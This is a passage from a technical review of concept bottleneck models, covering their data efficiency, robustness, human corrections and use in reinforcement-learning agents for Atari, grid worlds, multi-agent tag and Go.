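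They also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. An input X with d features determines k concepts C, apart from random noise with variance σ_C². The concepts determine the label Y, apart from noise with variance σ_Y²:

C = XB + ε₁ and Y = Cb + ε₂

The standard model fits one regression from X to Y. The independent CBM fits one from X to C and another from C to Y. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor from X. As the number of training examples n grows without limit,

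(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With k = 10, d = 1,000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.10, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. The standard model estimates 1,000 weights from labels with a total noise variance of 1.1, which gives an excess error of about 1,100/n. In the CBM, the label noise affects only ten weights and adds about 10/n. The regression from X to C has many more weights, but the concepts are much less noisy than the labels, so it adds about 100/n.

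The bottleneck model's advantage matters most when data is scarce. With 10,000 examples, its excess error is about 0.012, compared with about 0.12 for the unconstrained network. With a million, the excess errors are about 0.0001 and 0.001, both negligible next to the unavoidable error of 1.1.

The analysis also assumes that the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label. If a missing concept added 0.05 to the CBM's error regardless of the amount of data, the CBM would be better with fewer than about 21,000 examples and worse with more. When no concept is missing, the bound never exceeds 1 as long as there are no more concepts than features, so the analysis cannot explain why CBMs did worse on birds.

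It does not fully explain the knee result either. A predictor given the true signs had an error of 0.16, so σ_Y² is probably about 0.026. The sequential CBM's squared error was 0.175, so up to 0.149 of that could come from concept noise. In that case the ratio would be at least 0.85, and the CBM would need about 85% of the data instead of 25%. The real ratio may be lower, because some of the 0.149 comes from imperfect training and the networks are not linear.

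A synthetic task supports the prediction that CBMs are more robust to noisy labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts indicates whether one row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the black-box network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a CBM with a learned label predictor lost about five. A CBM given the correct rule lost no accuracy because it did not need the labels.

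Skirzyński and colleagues let models decline to classify a board, with a target of 99% accuracy on the boards they did classify. After training on 600 boards, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) classified 79.8% of the test boards and the black box 2.6%. When the handwriting was harder to read, the figures were 58.8% and 4.3%. The researchers think the black box did badly because it had to learn the whole rule at once, while the CBM could learn each check separately. The CBM also had 27 more labels per board.

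### Changed backgrounds and confounded medical images

A network can learn to recognise a bird species by its surroundings. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background to make the TravelingBirds dataset. In the training images, they paired each species with one kind of background, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. In the test images, they shuffled the pairs, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

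The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. The joint CBM was therefore 14.5 points more accurate than the standard model, whereas on the ordinary photographs it was 2.4 points less accurate. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each attribute, so a CBM is trained on examples of "black wings" against many kinds of background, and no single background predicts the attribute well.

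With species-level labels, a CBM could still recognise the forest path and predict the cuckoo's attributes from it. The joint CBM made more than twice as many errors on the pasted images as on ordinary photographs, so it may have done this some of the time, although pasted images may also be harder to classify.

Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If the concepts include a misleading cue, a CBM can rely on it explicitly. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test in which beds appeared with cats during training and with dogs during testing. When the researchers set the "cat" concept to zero, a linear CBM's accuracy on beds fell to 0%. Across six such shifts, a CBM with a different label predictor averaged 83.1% accuracy after the researchers removed the misleading concepts, 5.0 points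 higher than the linear CBM.

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tested a CBM called KnoBo on chest X-rays and skin lesions. A language model reads medical documents and proposes concepts as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". It then uses the text accompanying a separate collection of images to label those images for each concept. A simple classifier learns to detect each concept from these labels, and a linear layer combines the concepts into a diagnosis. An extra loss encourages each weight in that layer to have the sign the language model expects.

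The researchers built ten confounded datasets, five of X-rays and five of skin lesions. In one, the training images with the disease come from one sex and those without it come from the other, and the test images reverse the pattern. The other confounding factors include age, race, skin colour and hospital. On the reversed test images, KnoBo beat fine-tuned vision transformers by an average of 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin lesions. The paper's headline gain of 32.4% on confounded data is the average of these two figures, so it measures performance under a complete reversal, which is harsher than an ordinary change of hospital.

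Yang and colleagues also tested KnoBo on ten datasets with ordinary random splits. They report that it loses little accuracy when the test data resemble the training data, unlike bottleneck models in concurrent work, which did well on unfamiliar X-rays but much worse on familiar ones.

KnoBo's advantage may not come from the bottleneck. Its concept detectors were trained on separate images in which the disease was not deliberately linked to sex or age, and only its final linear layer was trained on the confounded images. The fine-tuned networks could adapt far more of their weights to the misleading pattern. A fairer comparison would use a network without a bottleneck, trained on the same additional images and text.

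Later evidence from a different kind of test is less favourable to CBMs. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a post-hoc CBM with a standard classifier on the same ResNet-50 backbone. The study used an image generator to make slightly altered versions of each image, either by adding noise to the generator's input or by switching some of the depicted concepts, and counted how often the predicted class changed. On birds, the CBM's predictions changed more often at every strength of alteration, but only the difference with five switched concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, both models' predictions rarely changed.

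In this test, a bird with five changed attributes may look like another species, so a changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake. The results show how sensitive the models are, not how accurate they would be on shifted data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck does not generally make a model more robust. They attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to different definitions of robustness and kinds of alteration.

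### Corrections by a person

On the knee task, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted signs with the values radiologists had recorded, starting with the signs whose correction helped most on validation data. Correcting the first two cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for the standard model.

This result compares a bottleneck model that gets help from an oracle with a baseline that gets none. The oracle is a simulated helper that always supplies the recorded value of a sign, and the recorded signs almost determine the grade, so much of the gain may come from the new information rather than the bottleneck. Researchers could test this by giving the baseline the same help, for instance by training it to accept the true values of two signs as extra inputs.

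Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require more careful human studies.

A CBM's accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how much it gains from corrections. With all ten signs corrected, the independent CBM was more accurate than the sequential and joint ones, although it had been slightly less accurate before. A linear label predictor benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, despite similar accuracy beforehand. In a joint CBM with a concept weight of only 0.01, correcting the signs slightly increased the error.

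Verghese and colleagues measured how often partial corrections make predictions worse. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Even with the extra loss term that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, the average label loss at some point rose above its level before any correction in 91.2% of the orders. Adding their own penalty for harmful corrections reduced this share to 51.4%. The increases in loss were usually small.

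### How good do the concepts and the corrector have to be?

Skirzyński and colleagues built a second benchmark to compare corrected CBMs directly with a black box. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers know the true rule but do not give it to the models. The training images show only six of the ten foot shapes that appear in the test images.

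The black box reached 88% accuracy. The table gives the CBM's accuracy before and after every concept was corrected on the robots that the benchmark selected for checking. The simulated expert is right about each concept 80% of the time, and the language model answers from the image.

| Source of the concepts | No correction | Perfect corrector | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
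| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| What annotators would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

The CBM clearly beat the black box only when it had the concepts from the true rule and a corrector who made no mistakes. When the simulated expert corrected the same concepts, the CBM's accuracy peaked at 88.6%, with at most one correction per robot. Further corrections lowered accuracy, probably because the expert replaced some correct predictions with wrong ones.

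The annotators' list fails because it describes only the six foot shapes in the training images. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat, but for a robot with a new foot shape, every foot concept is false. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With this list, three designs that pass additional image information to the label predictor, including the concept embedding model, also did not beat the black box.

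The kind of mistake a corrector makes also matters. On the first two lists, the language model and the simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time. But the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. The language model achieved 11% of the improvement that a perfect corrector would bring, while the expert achieved 42%.

With the three automated lists, even perfect corrections reduced accuracy. To find out why, the researchers replaced each concept score with the model's own yes/no answer, leaving every answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had relied on information in the exact scores (leakage), which any correction removes.

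On two real datasets, correcting the concepts also helped CBMs trained on human labels but not label-free CBMs. On the skin-lesion dataset Derm7pt, correcting all the concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%, while a label-free CBM went from 69.7% to 68.8%. On 25 bird species with per-image labels, a CBM trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while a label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The uncorrected label-free CBM was 14 points more accurate than the human-label CBM with all 312 attributes corrected. The bird figures come from a single training run.

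All of these experiments simulate the person who makes the corrections. The closest evidence about real people comes from Shin and colleagues' test on bird images, in which corrections taken from crowdworkers' answers mostly failed to help, though radiologists or ornithologists might do better.

### Separating the bottleneck from the extra labels

A CBM has a bottleneck and learns from concept labels, while a standard model does neither, so comparing their accuracy doesn't separate the two effects. Koh and colleagues' multitask network learns from the concept labels but has no bottleneck. The accuracy difference between the standard model and the multitask network estimates the effect of the labels, and the difference between the multitask network and the CBM estimates the effect of the bottleneck.

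| Task | Change in error from the concept labels | Change in error from the bottleneck | Accuracy gap of the joint CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | −1.3 points | +3.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Knee X-rays | −0.016 | −0.007 | −0.023 |

On the bird task, the multitask network beat every CBM, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy by more than the 2.4-point gap suggests. On the knee task, the concept labels alone account for about 70% of the CBM's advantage over the standard model. The remaining 0.007 is within the variation between training runs, so there is no clear evidence that the bottleneck itself helped. The split is approximate, because concept labels may help a network with a bottleneck more or less than one without.

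Koh and colleagues left the multitask network out of their data-efficiency and background experiments. It might also have matched the standard model when trained on a quarter of the knee X-rays, or avoided relying on the backgrounds in TravelingBirds. Until someone tests this, the results show that training with concepts can help, but not that the benefit requires predicting the label from the concepts alone.

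The same uncertainty affects later comparisons. Neither Rafferty and colleagues' chest X-ray baseline nor the black box in the robot and Sudoku benchmarks was trained on the concept labels. The hybrid CBM in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' face-recognition experiment comes closer to a control, because it had the concept labels without a strict bottleneck. It beat both the ordinary CBMs and the baseline. In their sheep study, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán ran the opposite control, a bottleneck without concept labels, and found almost no change in pain recognition.

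One of the robot experiments shows that training on concept labels can lower accuracy. The energy-based CBM, one of the designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, uses the same image features to predict the concepts and the label. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image, much like a multitask network. With the annotators' incomplete list of concepts, its accuracy averaged 74.6% over four training runs. When Skirzyński and colleagues removed the concept losses, accuracy rose to 82.5%. They conclude that learning the incomplete concepts had made the features less informative about the label.

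## Concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a program that plays a video game, makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. In a concept bottleneck agent, the concept predictor g turns each frame into concepts such as the ball's position, and f chooses an action from those concepts alone. The agent learns from rewards, such as points scored, rather than from labeled correct actions. Researchers measure its performance by the total reward per episode, which is usually one complete game. The accuracy gap therefore becomes a reward gap, which is the unconstrained agent's reward minus the concept agent's.

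Which frames need concept labels also depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent early in training rarely reaches the later stages of a game, so labels collected then may not cover the situations it meets once it has improved.

### How errors add up over an episode

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of a missing concept. An agent moves around a ring of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Each step earns one point in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. If the agent knows only whether its state is even, it can stay in odd states and leave even ones, which earns 9.5 points on average. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by 3, it cannot distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4, so it has to leave all three and its average falls to 9.1.

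Raman and colleagues also give a limit on the reward that an incomplete concept set can cost:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, 0.9 in this example. ε is the largest difference in total reward between taking the same action in two states with the same concept values, assuming the best possible play afterwards. Staying put is worth 10 points in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 and the limit is 380 points. But no agent can earn more than 10 points in this task, and the largest actual loss from any starting state is 0.9. The formula guarantees that nothing is lost when ε is zero, but it is a poor guide to the size of other losses.

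Mistakes in predicting concepts can accumulate over a game. If an agent misreads a vital concept in 1% of frames and every misreading ends the game, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 frames and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. In many games, however, a paddle that moves the wrong way in one frame can move back in the next, so the performance lost at the same concept accuracy can range from almost none to almost all, depending on the game.

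### Atari agents with true object positions

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) built for nine Atari games. The agents receive a list of objects and their positions, which software reads from the game's memory instead of the screen. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that people can read.

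The baseline is a convolutional network that receives the last four frames. Both kinds of agent trained with PPO on 20 million frames. In the "guided" version, a person removed concepts that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added extra rewards. The table gives average scores over three training seeds.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Unconstrained network | Unconstrained network, older game version |
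|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

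Without guidance, the SCoBots matched or beat the network in every game except Freeway, where they trailed by 0.8 points. Several of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs, but the lead in Asterix is clear.

The baseline may have been weak, however. In an older version of the games, the same network scored twice as much as the SCoBots in Asterix and more than three times as much as the guided SCoBots in Kangaroo. The newer version is harder because it repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time. The researchers also trained the networks for the older version with clipped rewards, a common Atari technique that they did not use in the main comparison. They report no SCoBot scores for the older version, so the reward gap against a stronger baseline is unknown.

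The guided agent scored 21 points below the network in Boxing, which contradicts the paper's statement that SCoBots perform at least on par in all games. The likely cause is that the person guiding the agent had removed the concepts for previous position, speed and velocity, so its inputs showed where both boxers were but not how they were moving.

Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the bottleneck agent received extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags. The unconstrained network did not receive these rewards, so its lower score does not show that the bottleneck itself improved performance.

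In Kangaroo, an agent can score highly without doing what the game's designers intended. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The network and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level, but guided SCoBots did after the researchers added a reward for approaching the joey.

Agents that read object positions from memory avoid perception errors. To simulate these errors, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of objects at random and shifted positions, typically by three pixels along each axis. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the decision tree did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. However, random noise may be easier to handle than a real detector's systematic mistakes. The researchers say that using a learned object detector at test time lowers performance. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement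 Learning agents* (2024) continues this work with object detectors that learn without labels.

Object lists also omit some information. Delfosse and colleagues name *Ms. Pac-Man* as a game that needs more than an object list, because the agent has to navigate a maze.

### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled enemy each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the enemy follow the ball with a short delay, so the enemy's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's (r = 0.996). An agent can therefore play well by copying the enemy.

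The researchers then made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the unconstrained network fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and gave no sign of the problem.

When the researchers removed the enemy from the concept list, the new agent scored about the same in the ordinary game (17.5, compared with 17.2 before) and could also play against the invisible enemy. It never receives the enemy's position, so hiding the enemy doesn't change its input. A network trained on frames with the enemy erased might be just as robust, but the bottleneck let people discover the shortcut and remove it by deleting one object from a list.

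### Predicting concepts from pixels with few labels

An agent that works from the screen needs concept labels for its training frames. Ordinary joint training uses a label for every frame, which came to between 1 and 15 million frames in the five tasks studied by Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*. Their method needs at most 5,000. It works in rounds:

1. The current agent plays, and the method keeps a random 2% or 10% of the frames, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.
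2. Five concept predictors examine the kept frames, and the method requests labels for those on which they disagree most.
3. The agent's concept predictor trains on all the labels collected so far. It then stays fixed while the agent practises choosing actions.

In PixelCartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the four concepts are the position and velocity of each. DoorKey and DynamicObstacles are small grid worlds with 12 and 11 concepts, and the other two tasks are Boxing and Pong. The table gives averages over five seeds for three labelling budgets per task. Reward is shown as a percentage of what an agent earns when it receives the true concepts. Concept error is the mean squared error for PixelCartPole and the share of wrong predictions for the other tasks.

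| Task | Labelled frames | Reward | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o labels, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 300 / 400 / 500 | 28% / 77% / 100% | 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 6% |
| DoorKey | 100 / 200 / 300 | 77% / 93% / 99% | 0.26 / 0.09 / 0.05 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 100 / 200 / 300 | 96% / 98% / 99% | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 88% |
| Boxing | 1,000 / 2,000 / 3,000 | 94% / 98% / 100% | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 22% |
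| Pong | 1,000 / 3,000 / 5,000 | 99% / 100% / 100% | 0.65 / 0.43 / 0.24 | 13% |

The pole-balancing agent needed accurate concepts, whereas the Pong agent earned 99% of the reference reward even though 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. Each Pong concept has between 88 and 704 possible values, and a prediction counts as wrong if it is off by even one, so many of the errors may be too small to change the agent's move.

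Collecting labels in rounds mattered most in PixelCartPole. With all 500 labels collected in one round, the agent earned 53% of the reference reward, compared with 100% after four rounds. In DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing, the agent earned at least 98% after one round, so the changing mix of frames was a serious problem in only one of the four tasks tested.

Labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, worked fairly well in the two grid worlds but failed in the other three tasks. GPT-4o had trouble estimating velocities and exact pixel positions. Newer models may do better.

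The reference agent also acts from the concepts, so these percentages measure only the reward lost through errors in g and in training f, not any loss from information missing from the concept list. The reference agent scored 86 in Boxing and 21 in Pong, where 21 is the highest possible score. The unconstrained networks of Delfosse and colleagues scored 90 to 99.5 in Boxing and 16 to 21 in Pong. This suggests a small gap in Boxing and none in Pong, although the training and possibly the game versions differed. The Pong concepts describe only the ball and the agent's own paddle, so the perfect score confirms that an agent does not need to know where the enemy is in Pong.

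### Too few concepts or too many mistakes

Raman and colleagues varied the number of concepts and their accuracy separately. They used six seeds in each of five tasks: pole balancing, a key-and-door grid world, Pong, Boxing and insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes. Their concepts are true-or-false statements such as "the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1".

In the grid world, more accurate concepts helped the agent learn faster, and more concepts raised its final reward. In pole balancing, both the accuracy and the number of concepts limited the final reward. On a reward scale from 0 to 100, agents with two concepts never exceeded 38, since two yes/no values can distinguish only four situations. Agents with 85% concept accuracy never exceeded 43, but agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy reached 77.

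An accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in the grid world but not for near-optimal play in Pong or insulin dosing. Ye and colleagues obtained a near-perfect Pong score with 65% concept error. The two results are compatible because a wrong yes/no value can put the ball on the wrong side of the paddle, whereas a position off by one pixel usually does no harm.

The choice of concepts also affects reward. Raman and colleagues' method selects concepts that separate states in which the same action leads to different rewards. In the grid world, it selected the direction the agent was facing, which two simpler methods left out. With true concept values and a quarter of the available concepts, agents using its concepts earned 28% more reward than agents using those selected by the best alternative method.

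Neither Ye and colleagues nor Raman and colleagues compared their agents with an unconstrained network that learns from the same pixels. Raman and colleagues also passed raw concept scores to f, so leakage may have raised the rewards of agents that predicted their concepts.

### Teams of agents

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The agents received each robot's position, velocity and orientation directly, so they did not have to interpret images. The concepts were the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker was within range, and the relative position and orientation of each opponent.

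The table gives the defenders' win rates for teams of two, three and five. The simulated results are averages over two training seeds, and the robot results come from 20 games per agent. The agent with a side channel learned only the first three concepts.

| Agent | Simulation, 2 / 3 / 5 per team | Real robots, 2 per team | Real robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, all concepts | 83% / 74% / 78% | 25% | 95% |
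| Three concepts and a side channel | 51% / 55% / 32% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% / 16% / 31% | 35% | – |

The strict bottleneck agent won far more simulated games than the unconstrained agent, but the unconstrained agent had failed to learn the game properly. It drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever its opponents did. The concept labels alone may have helped the other agents avoid this, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test an agent with the labels but no bottleneck.

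Relative position and orientation were the essential concepts. Without them, the strict bottleneck's win rate in the two-robot game fell from 83% to 23%, almost as low as the baseline's. A side channel raised the win rate to 51%, but results varied widely between seeds.

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made the concept predictions much worse. The strict bottleneck won five of its 20 games and the unconstrained agent seven, a difference that could easily be chance. With every concept corrected at every step, the strict bottleneck won 19. The agent with a side channel did not improve, because its concepts did not include position and orientation, so nobody could correct that information.

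Grupen, Jaques and colleagues used concept bottlenecks for multi-agent tasks in 2022, and Delfosse and colleagues describe performance in both studies as competitive. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) presents a design in which each agent acts only on its own concept estimates. If two agents collide, an engineer can check which one misjudged the other's position.

### How few tasks researchers have tested

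*Prism* (2026) reports no measurable loss from a bottleneck in agents that play Go against the program GnuGo. One bottleneck agent won every game. When the researchers replaced the moves linked to a single concept with random legal ones, its win rate fell to 51.8%, which they describe as close to that of a random player. If random play wins about half the games, the opponent is too weak to reveal a modest loss of skill. The comparison with one unconstrained baseline, a DQN agent, was also uneven, because the DQN agent still made some random moves during testing and the bottleneck agent did not.

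The experiments with reported rewards or win rates cover about 15 distinct tasks, and three of the studies use both Pong and Boxing. Only the experiments on the nine Atari games, the game of tag and Go include an unconstrained baseline. The Atari and tag agents received object positions directly, so those results do not show how much reward an agent loses when it has to predict its concepts from pixels.
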